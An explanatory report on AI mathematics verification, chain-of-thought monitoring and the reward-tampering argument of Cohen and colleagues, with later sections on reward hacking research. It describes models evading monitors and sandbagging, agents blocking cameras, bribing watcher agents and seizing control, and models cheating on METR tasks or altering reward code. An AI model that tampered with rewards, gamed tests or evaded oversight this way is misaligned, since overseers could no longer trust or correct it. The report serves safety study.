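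OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, tested this arrangement on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 mathematics manuscripts. They covered 372 problems and came from an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so it claimed progress on about 9 per cent of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. An average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company also said that most results came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent reports in *OpenAI just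 posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

A Lean proof guarantees only the statement that someone typed into Lean. If someone formalising Goldbach's conjecture wrote "odd" instead of "prime", Lean would accept a short proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers, which is true but trivial. People therefore have to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem. This is much less work than checking the proof, but four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched.

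A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a different kind of mismatch in an earlier OpenAI result. In September the company had published a written proof and a Lean proof for a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds that the two proofs use different arguments. At one step, for example, the written proof relies on a result from earlier literature that the Lean proof does not use. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can therefore have good reason to believe a result even when the paper they are reading gives a different proof from the Lean one.

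Readers have to check the argument themselves when a result has no Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of these results could contain errors, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two borrowed from it. It also revised fourteen more. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

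Independent checking was still far from complete at the end of November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) includes an account by Melissa Lee of Monash University of a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

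These complaints are mostly about bad writing, not about ideas that no person could grasp. Mathematicians who studied an earlier result by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading released model, understood it well enough to trace its key step to papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary", according to Scientific American.

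Experts are short of time, because a model can produce a result in hours that may take them weeks to check. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of summaries, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Secrecy can also prevent even capable experts from checking a result. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had put Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, on a firm mathematical footing. According to the Hindustan Times, the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it.

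### Reading the machine's reasoning

Lean cannot check whether an agent's next action is safe, because nobody has written down exactly what "safe" means. For agents, developers have relied partly on a less exact check, which is to monitor the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or act. A person or another program can read this text, called the chain of thought, and look for signs of trouble. If a model is planning something its operators would forbid, the text can show this before the model acts.

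OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on tasks involving sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the more technical model card calls the decline "substantial".

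OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends to do. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and inferred that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging if the flagging detects misbehaviour equally well in both models. But if it depends partly on reading their reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

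Part of the problem comes from how developers design models. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass calculations through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Developers can avoid designs that make reasoning harder to read, though they may give up some efficiency.

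OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to examine models beyond reading their chain of thought. The AlphaZero study is an early example, since its researchers worked from the network's internal numbers without relying on explanations from the program. But that program had no reason to hide useful chess ideas, and finding a handful that people could learn still took considerable work.

A weaker but trusted model could also supervise a stronger one. Lee tried an informal version when she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's October manuscripts. It described at least one of the prominent results as "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. A person who cannot follow the paper cannot tell whether the older model found a real error or failed to understand a correct proof, and so still needs a Lean proof or an expert.

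Human supervisors have similar trouble. In February 2026 OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems set by mathematicians. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such work is hard to verify without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five attempts were probably correct, but that experts found an error in one the company had been confident about. Specialists were still reviewing several others after publication. An operator who has to approve an agent's actions as they happen could not wait for such a review.

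### Whether an opaque machine is likely to be a weak one

Another reply in Mind Matters came from the business professor Gary Smith, who argued that an algorithm nobody can understand is as likely to be weak as strong. According to the article, such algorithms had failed to produce useful results in medicine and were considered a nightmare in criminal justice. Smith (2019) had earlier explained that he expected this because computers find patterns in data but cannot judge whether the patterns make sense, since they understand nothing about the real world. If the algorithm is hidden, people cannot make that judgment either.

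Smith is right that opacity is not evidence of ability. His argument applies best where nobody can quickly test the output, as with many of the medical diagnoses and job applications he mentions. A hospital may use a worthless diagnostic program for years before anyone notices. The three withdrawn manuscripts also fit his argument, because they looked like mathematics but were wrong.

Smith's argument is much weaker where a system has passed a test that does not depend on anyone understanding the system. AlphaZero could beat everyone at chess before Smith wrote. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on mathematical problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that each result solves its problem or makes substantial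 progress on it. Lean would not accept a coincidental pattern in the data as a proof, and if the formal statements are right, it would not accept a mistaken proof either. The October release added many more results with Lean proofs. These models are opaque but strong in mathematics, whatever they understand about the real world.

Mathematics suits AI models unusually well, because a computer can check exactly whether an answer is right. Success there doesn't show that the same models would be good at running a company or planning an attack, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. Smith also warned that the real danger was people's belief that computers are smarter than they are. That warning matters more as the machines improve, because people who have seen a hundred correct results are less likely to check the next one.

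## The argument that a reward-maximising machine would leave nothing for people

In the reward story, operators could understand every line of the machine's program and still lose control of it, because the danger comes from what the machine can learn about its own reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, trace this danger to an ambiguity in what the reward means. People send an agent a high reward to show that something about the world pleases them, and the agent has to work out what it is. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased them, and nothing it observes afterwards can prove this wrong.

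### Two explanations of the same rewards

The thought experiment greatly favours the designers by assuming that the box that rates the world between 0 and 1 is never wrong. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen said that nobody has shown convincingly how to skip the box and turn an instruction like "make the world better" into a program that picks actions as we intended. Today's chatbots do follow written instructions, but their developers trained them to do so partly with rewards.

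To get the number from the box to the agent, a camera films the display, a program recognises the digits, and a wire carries the result to the agent's computer. A chess program starts with the rules of chess, but nobody can give this agent the rules of the real world, so it has to learn them from experience.

Suppose the box has shown 0.58, 0.61 and 0.60, and the agent has received those numbers as rewards. One explanation is that reward equals the number on the box. Another is that reward equals the number the camera reads. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, and this section calls them the box hypothesis and the camera hypothesis. Other explanations are possible, such as that reward equals the number on the wire, but the argument needs only two. Both fit the record, and both would still fit after another million days of normal operation, because the camera would still be reading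 what the box displayed.

The box and camera hypotheses make different predictions only when the camera sees something other than the number on the box. If the agent holds up a slip of paper reading "1" while the box shows 0.6, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because its reward depends on what the camera reads, and this rules out the box hypothesis. A change on the box affects the agent only if it also reaches the camera, so no experiment could favour the box hypothesis, and testing can only move the agent away from what its designers meant.

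If the agent had stayed with the box hypothesis, the story would have ended well, because the agent could raise the number only by improving the world. Cohen allows that it might still gather power to make sure things went well. In a more realistic version, a person types in how satisfied they are. An agent convinced that reward depends on real satisfaction has a reason not to take over the world, since the person would probably object.

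### What a test is worth

An agent may have good reason to test a hypothesis that it thinks is almost certainly false. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose it has a million steps left, usually receives 0.6 per step, and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of one in a thousand. If that hypothesis is true, a slip of paper will raise every remaining reward from 0.6 to 1. The expected gain from testing is

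0.001 × (1 − 0.6) × 1,000,000 = 400.

The test takes one step, so the machine can lose at most 0.6, the whole reward for that step. If the box hypothesis is true, it loses even less, because the box still shows 0.6 behind the paper.

Now suppose the agent has only one step left. The expected gain falls to 0.001 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.0004, and the possible loss is still 0.6. The agent has no time to use what it might learn, so it leaves the camera alone.

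| Steps left | Probability of the camera hypothesis | Expected gain from testing | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 400 | 0.6 |
| 1,500 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.0004 | 0.6 |

With a probability of one in a thousand, testing becomes worthwhile at a horizon of about 1,500 steps. The last row shows that a long horizon is not enough if the agent is nearly certain of the box hypothesis from the start. Cohen said in the interview that an agent clearly shouldn't bother to test if it cares about only its next five rewards and thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other.

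### Why the agent never has enough energy

Once the agent has a perfect score, it can raise its expected total only by making that score more secure. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that something will knock the paper away at the start of the million steps and the agent will lose every later reward. Reducing that chance to one in ten million raises the expected total by up to 0.9. The gain is tiny, but the agent has no better use for its resources. People are reluctant to use energy, and Cohen said it was unclear how anyone would build that reluctance into an agent. Designers could subtract a penalty for energy use from the reward, but the penalty would no longer reach an agent that controls what the camera sees.

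In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter point out that people need energy too, to grow food, so the agent would have to compete with them for it. Whether a machine could physically win that competition is a separate question.

The interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't simply edit its own memory, which seems far easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut it down, perhaps the next day, so the edit would bring very little reward in the long run. To keep a perfect score forever, the agent would have to protect the altered memory from people, just as it would have to protect the camera.

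He used the same reasoning to doubt that a moderately advanced agent would cause a moderate disaster. If it did anything that looked bad without first taking over, people would switch it off and it would lose its future reward. This makes the argument hard to check in advance, because an agent that understood its situation but was too weak to take over would have a reason to behave well, and so would an agent that had learned exactly what its designers wanted.

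### The six assumptions

The argument needs six assumptions, which in plain words are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent can think of explanations for what happens around it at least as well as people can.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of finding things out, and acts on the result.
3. It does not start with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply, whichever of them it believes.
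5. If nobody could conceivably prove a feat impossible, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably achieve it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen defended the argument's assumptions one by one in a 2022 essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Peer reviewers can check whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but whether real machines will satisfy them is a matter of judgment.

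Cohen illustrates the agent's ability to form explanations with a machine that treats depressed patients. It could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it was at least as good at guessing what was causing a patient's depression and what might help. He also imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game working out what earns points. The argument is weak here because an agent might explain the world very well without forming any view about its reward, just as a chess program can win games without representing that a reward exists. Researchers disagree about whether trained systems pursue reward at all. Cohen replies that an agent in a new setting must treat some observation as evidence of success, and could then interfere with that observation.

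On the value of information, he argues that an agent cannot act extremely competently in the world if it chooses badly what to learn about. He does not present this assumption as a law, because he has designed an agent on paper that breaks it. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it, unless someone deliberately prevents this.

Whether the assumption about bias holds depends heavily on where the agent works. For a program that has only ever seen chess positions, "the world is a chessboard and I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than an account of a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. Such a program might never give the second account much weight. An agent that does useful work in the world already has to represent computers and cameras, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity. Cohen compares an agent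 that dismisses this hypothesis without evidence to a dogmatic person, who would probably dismiss many true ideas as well.

Small artificial worlds can still be very useful. AlphaTensor, for example, searches a limited set of possibilities for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers. Cohen answers that people had to recognise that this problem was worth solving, and that a very advanced agent would be better at finding such problems, so its operators would have little incentive to confine it. But this is a prediction about what operators will want, and those who took his wider argument seriously would have a strong incentive to confine the agent.

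The interviewers suggested a more direct way to create the bias: during training, designers could cover the camera and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen pointed out that they would have to send this message somehow, perhaps by pressing a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Enough such tricks might make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignored it, and he said he would like people to investigate whether that could work.

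Cohen thinks anyone who claims that even a brilliant agent could not find a test that sacrifices little reward has to justify that claim for the setting in question. The calculation above, however, left out the operators. If they see the agent slide a piece of paper in front of the camera, they may switch the agent off, and at 0.6 per step it would lose nearly 600,000 in future rewards. A one-in-a-thousand risk of that would reduce its expected reward by about 600, more than the expected gain of 400, so the test would be worthwhile only if the risk was below about one in 1,500. An agent that thought the two hypotheses equally likely could accept any risk below one in four, and a clever agent might find a test that nobody noticed. Good surveillance would therefore be much better at deterring an agent that doubted the camera hypothesis than one that took it seriously.

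To get from tampering to taking over the world, the argument relies on the assumption about feats that nobody can prove impossible. Even an agent that can only display text might persuade someone to run a program for it. Cohen cites a 2002 role-playing experiment in which Yudkowsky played the machine and tried to talk people out of keeping it confined. Two of the three players gave him wider access, though they had been sure he couldn't persuade them. A game with three players is weak evidence. The reasoning is also loose, because many feats that nobody can prove impossible will never be achieved.

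The assumption that the stronger player wins is nearly true by definition, because Cohen uses "sufficiently advanced" to mean an agent that could take over the world if it wanted to. He makes no claim about a machine that is merely as clever as Einstein. Someone who doubts that any machine could outwit humanity therefore doubts that sufficiently advanced agents will ever exist. That doubt is reasonable, and the paper's argument about reward doesn't address it.

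Of the six, Cohen himself thinks that the assumptions about seeking information, bias and cheap tests are the likeliest to fail.

### Agents that would leave the camera alone

Cohen and colleagues discuss five kinds of agent that might avoid the problem, each by breaking at least one assumption.

The simplest is a myopic agent, which cares about its reward only over a short period. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned with the next hour would take over the world. But it might break the clock so that the hour never officially ended. Breaking a clock may take much less time than seizing power, so designers would have to consider how long that takes too. Many people also want machines that plan far ahead.

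*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) combines the short horizon with a physical barrier. An agent and its human operator share a sealed room, and the agent cares only about the rewards it receives before the door opens. It can print text for the operator, who rewards useful answers. Sensors end the session if the seal is at risk. The agent may learn from all its earlier sessions, so it can become very knowledgeable without caring about later rewards. It might still manipulate the operator for more reward, but it would gain nothing from a plot that brought rewards only after the operator left. However, its users get only what the operator can understand and carry out of the room. Cohen admits that the room would be an ordeal to set up, and he expects few developers to build one unless the law requires it.

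A later approach keeps the short horizon and leaves the planning to someone else. In a test from *MONA* (2025), an agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera watches it and ends the game after the first. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push every box into the hole. With two boxes, this earns two points instead of one. The agent loses 0.01 points per step and the game lasts at most 50 steps, so it loses at most half a point and always scores higher by blocking the camera. The designers' own measure subtracts a point for the second box, which brings the score to zero.

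Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so an agent that maximises only immediate reward has no reason to do it. To make such an agent useful, an overseer who looks further ahead adds approval to each step that leads to a good outcome. On the grid, the researchers computed the ideal behaviour and used it as the overseer. In the real world, a person would have to judge whether a step was wise, and the grandmasters had the same problem when checking AlphaZero's moves.

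Cohen's preferred way to avoid this outcome is imitation learning, in which a machine predicts what a person would do and does that. He argues that no human has ever taken over the world, so a machine that did so would be a very bad imitation. He acknowledges that not everyone in AI safety agrees that imitators would be safe, but he worries more that people will want machines that do better than people.

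Quantilization, proposed by the researcher Jessica Taylor, tries to get some of that extra performance while staying close to human behaviour. A quantilizer might, for example, imitate what a person does in the best tenth of cases, judged by reward. Any action is then at most ten times as likely as it was for the person, so something the person would do once in a million times happens at most once in 100,000. A quantilizer that aims for the best trillionth of cases would be much more capable, and Cohen thinks it would still be unlikely to take over the world if it modelled the person exactly.

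But an imitator's picture of what people do is never exact. In an unfamiliar situation, a sensible imitator gives a small probability to many actions because it can't rule them out. If it gives a one-in-a-million probability to an action that no person would take, and that action has the highest expected reward, the action makes up the entire best trillionth, so the quantilizer will choose it every time. Cohen has worked on an imitator that avoids this by giving probability only to actions it is confident a person would take. When it is unsure, it asks for another demonstration.

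A risk-averse agent judges every plan by the worst outcome that any plausible hypothesis predicts. Ordinary behaviour has always earned a reward of about 0.6, and every good hypothesis predicts that it will continue to. Nobody has ever covered the camera, so some plausible hypothesis will predict a reward of 0 for that, and the agent won't try it. When every plan looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act in its place, and in time it does at least as well as the mentor. The difficulty is making it pessimistic enough not to try the slip of paper, but not so pessimistic that it never improves on its mentor. Cohen was more hopeful about this design than about most. He thought a recent version using two competing neural networks might lead to a safe superhuman agent if scaled up, though he was having trouble making a practical version himself.

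In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent receives no reward. It watches what people do, infers what they are trying to achieve and pursues that. But the agent sees human actions only as recordings on some machine, which creates a similar ambiguity. It may infer that people act to make their lives better, or that they act to put recordings of human actions on that machine. The second idea sounds absurd, and Cohen grants that an agent might dismiss it more readily than the camera hypothesis. An agent that did adopt it would have a motive to seize the machine and keep the recordings coming.

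Cohen later added the case of an agent that stops receiving rewards and knows that it has. It can no longer test the two hypotheses, so its best option is to act on both. In the thought experiment, it would tape a "1" in front of the camera and guard it, but it would also devote vast resources to raising the number on the box, which would benefit people. But it could learn nothing more about what its designers wanted, and Cohen doubts that many developers would give up continued learning without a good reason.

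### Safeguards against an agent that still wants the signal

Cohen is sceptical of other safeguards, which leave the motive in place and try to stop the agent from acting on it. For instance, designers could build an agent that always plans as if nobody will press its off switch, so that it has no reason to disable the switch. But the agent might start a second program to guard the camera, and switching off the agent would not stop that program.

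Designers could also set somewhat less advanced agents to watch the most advanced one. Cohen argues that if the watchers also maximise reward, the advanced agent can offer them a perfect score forever in return for their silence, and they have no reason to refuse. The argument is weaker if the watchers can't trust the offer, and it doesn't apply to watchers that only imitate people, since they aren't trying to maximise reward.

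Another idea is to use the agent's forecasts as an alarm. If the designers never give a reward above 0.9 and can see that the agent expects a reward of 1, they know that it plans to tamper with its reward. This could work well as long as they respond by shutting the agent down. If they instead train it to avoid setting off the alarm, it has a reason to tamper and give itself a reward of exactly 0.9.

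### Removing the motive

In 2011, before Cohen and colleagues' paper, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an agent that prefers a false signal. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) restates their reasoning. A reinforcement learner receives a reward of 1 at every step inside the box and a lower average reward outside it. As the agent explores, it becomes more confident that such a device exists, and eventually it chooses to use it. Ring and Orseau thought that agents seeking a fixed goal or accurate predictions would also use the box, while an agent seeking knowledge would not do so consistently. Hibbard noted that their arguments were not complete proofs. Cohen and colleagues explain how an agent could make the same choice without a special device, because an ordinary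 camera leaves room for doubt about what the reward means.

Tom Everitt, Hutter and two colleagues looked for designs that would remove an agent's motive to tamper with its reward. Their paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes tampering with the reward program, which turns information about the world into a number, from tampering with the information itself, such as the picture from a camera. They argue that isolating or encrypting the equipment would not be enough, because a capable agent could probably get past most defences.

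Their example for the reward program is a grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also stand on two switches that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

An agent could instead judge every imagined future by its present reward program. It would then gain nothing from flipping the switches, because its present program would give a future full of rocks the same score even if a later program would score it higher. But if the agent takes into account that a different program would change its later behaviour, it will avoid the user to keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose an agent that plans as if its program would never change. This agent does not avoid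 the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

They also describe agents that try to learn the right reward. One treats the user's corrections as evidence about what the user really wants, so it goes to the user as soon as it can. It might go too far and interrogate people by force to get more evidence. It could also ignore a good correction if its designers wrongly specified how corrections relate to wishes. Another agent tries to work out what the reward program would have become if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless routine, such as walking to the user and staying there. It has no motive to manipulate the user, because the answer depends on what would have happened without manipulation.

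None of this stops the agent from tampering with its camera. In a second version of the grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. An ordinary learner covers its view with four fake diamonds, walks to the goal area and collects a high reward. Everitt and colleagues, following a suggestion from Hibbard, propose calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. An agent with a covered lens can still keep track of where the real diamonds are, since it needs to predict what it will see when the pictures come off. It therefore gains nothing from fooling the camera.

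The proposal works only if the reward program can read the agent's beliefs correctly. This is manageable on a grid, but the beliefs of an agent that has learned about the real world from experience may be millions of unlabelled numbers, and someone has to find out which of them stand for "the world is good". If designers do this by comparing the numbers with past examples, they face the original problem again, because the box and the camera agreed in every past example. Cohen calls the solution unworkable in general because designers would have to supply a perfect model of the world by hand. That seems too strong, since Everitt and colleagues allow for agents that learn their own models. But they do not explain how to read such a model reliably or how to write a good reward, and they say that turning their principles into practical programs is still to be done.

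### What present systems have

Commercial chatbots already have some of these protections, mostly by accident. Developers first train them to imitate human writing by predicting it, then use rewards to improve them. Cohen noted in 2022 that OpenAI's main method for this second step penalised them for straying too far from the original imitator, which works somewhat like quantilization. But the company set the strength of the penalty to get the best performance. Cohen expected the penalty to shrink as reinforcement learning improved, because keeping a machine close to human behaviour limits how far it can surpass humans.

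A chatbot that is rewarded for a single reply also has a short horizon. Developers weaken this protection when they train agents on tasks with many steps, because an early step can then lead to reward much later, as it does for the agent that blocks the camera. Most chatbots receive no reward while answering the public, so they resemble the agent that can no longer test where its reward comes from. This does not protect anyone during training, when chatbots still receive rewards.

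Current AI systems mostly lack the more demanding ways to avoid this outcome. Commercial agents that browse the web and run code are far from isolated in a sealed room. Risk-averse agents that defer to a mentor, and agents whose reward depends on their beliefs, remain mostly limited to theory and small experiments.

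## Whether trained systems pursue their reward

The reward-maximising story depends on a machine that pursues its reward. Developers don't write that aim into today's AI systems, so it would have to come from training.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained systems mostly will not pursue their reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Cohen's agent fits this definition because it would choose putting a "1" in front of the camera over making the world better.

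Turner's main example is a robot that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the calculations that led to the success, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Turner asks why the robot would press the button itself if it later learned what the button does, since its training strengthened calculations about trash and none about buttons. A clever robot could also predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave the trash on the floor. That gives it a reason not to press the button, just as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser has a reason to resist a new goal.

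Turner argues that training favours anything that goes along with reward as strongly as it favours seeking reward. This is a reply to the objection that training ought to favour agents that seek reward, because it favours whatever earns the most reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. Turner also gives the broader example of evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, though few people make that their overriding aim.

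Some learning methods are proven to find the behaviour that earns the most reward, but Turner points out that the proofs assume very thorough exploration. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent trained by such a method would eventually go there and take it. Real agents can't explore that thoroughly, because a robot that tried every action once would soon destroy itself.

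Turner accepts that a machine built explicitly to maximise reward would be dangerous. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that would kill people and then give itself reward forever. It was devised by Hutter, one of Cohen's co-authors. But Turner knows of no real training process that leads towards AIXI. He later added that his essay is about methods that directly strengthen rewarded behaviour. Cohen and colleagues write about agents that learn how the world produces reward and plan accordingly, so the two sides are partly discussing different machines.

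In the essay, Turner also expected capable agents to have some weaker desire for reward alongside their main aims. He allowed that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because reward may be the only thing that solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common. He had not yet analysed language models, which read vast amounts of text before anyone rewards them. That text includes discussion of rewards, graders and machines that cheat, so a language model may already have thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, unlike a robot that has never come across the idea. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one.

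Others think he was wrong about more than language models. According to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that a broad range of learning methods produce agents that aim at reward. The person who started the discussion asked for proofs or experiments showing how broad that range is.

Even if Turner is right, people might still lose control of the button. His colleague Quintin Pope remarked that the robot would probably want control of it to stop anyone from changing its aims. The robot would then have a motive other than reward for taking the button.

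### Cohen's reply, the monk and the honest player

Cohen bases his reply on an agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he says he asked critics on Twitter how such an agent could do well without testing ideas about where reward comes from. They answered that, like people, it would start with a rough idea of what counts as success in a game and refine that idea through play. Cohen replied that when reward measures success, finding out what causes success is the same as finding out what causes reward. He also expects an agent that has found this approach useful in games to try it elsewhere.

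He put the point more simply on the podcast Hear This Idea, asking whether a machine could really collect reward far better than any person without trying to. He uses "reward" to mean any observation that an agent treats as evidence about its goal. A chatbot whose learned goal is to hear "perfect, that's great" is a reward maximiser in this sense, and it could get those words by interfering with the microphone.

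Part of the dispute is therefore about words. Cohen says an agent believes reward comes from winning at chess, while others say it just wants to win at chess, and he acknowledges that the two descriptions mean the same thing. The two sides still disagree about whether a capable agent would stay fixed on chess or remain open to other ways of earning reward. Cohen regards the agent that keeps running to the right as too limited to be dangerous. If the prize were on the left, a more advanced agent would try one direction, see whether it earned reward and change its behaviour at once. But it could do this only if it still received rewards, and most chatbots receive none once they are in use.

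Cohen also thinks evolution is a poor guide to AI training. Evolution is slow, and it can test a behaviour only when real creatures try it. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training program with a model of the world could simulate a sperm bank, work out which behaviour would leave the most descendants, and adjust the agent before it encountered one. As training methods improve, he expects them to remove behaviour that falls short of the maximum much faster than evolution does.

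One reader of Cohen's essay responded with the example of a monk who understands that a drug would feel better than any meditation, but declines it because taking it would make him want the drug instead of what he values now. He has worked out where the reward comes from, as Cohen says an advanced agent must, but he doesn't pursue it. Another reader described a video game player who wants to get a high score without cheating. This player studies the scoring system as closely as a reward maximiser would and behaves differently only when there is a chance to rig the scoreboard.

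Cohen answered that the agent's deeper reasons don't matter. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, anyone could predict his arrest without knowing why he went. This is a good answer for an agent that pursues the score by any available route, but it doesn't show that the monk would take the drug or that the player would cheat.

Turner has shown that rewarding a system in training does not by itself make reward its goal. Cohen has shown that an agent that must learn new goals has to follow some signal, and that someone could in principle interfere with that signal. Neither argument settles whether a trained system will cheat when it could score well without doing the task, which depends on what its training rewarded. Training strengthens any attempts to rig the score that the developer misses, but if the developer catches them all, it produces something like a system that does the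 task honestly.

### Cheating on the test and changing the score

A model that writes a program to print only the answers an automatic test expects has exploited a faulty test, while one that changes the record of its score has tampered with the reward process. Either behaviour may arise because training strengthened a habit of making tests pass, much as it strengthened the robot's habit of picking up trash. A model whose lasting goal was reward would also seek it in unfamiliar situations, and would abandon the task if that brought more reward.

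In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether minor cheating could lead to tampering. They trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that rewarded dishonesty, starting with flattery and moving on to more serious cheating. The final task, which was not part of the training, gave the model a chance to alter the code that calculated its reward. It did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. The model therefore tampered without being trained to. But the researchers had trained it on earlier forms of cheating and made the opportunity easy to see. It still almost always passed up the chance, which a model that mainly pursued reward would have had little reason to do.

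Anthropic studied the subject again in late 2025, using training tasks like those it uses for its commercial models. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also behaved worse in unrelated situations. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such models come to treat approval from the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, as separate from doing the task properly. They report that developers can partly prevent the wider effects with "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it is no longer disobedience. This spread of bad behaviour matters for safety whether or not models pursue reward, because a flaw in a programming test can affect behaviour far from programming. It is weaker evidence for the reward story, because a model can misbehave without seeking reward.

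Cheating is now common enough to interfere with attempts to measure what models can do. METR reported cheating by leading models in 2025. In June 2026, when it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model found out about hidden tests, and in another it obtained the source code that gave the expected answer.

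METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated the horizon with such attempts excluded and with them counted as successes.

| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | not given |

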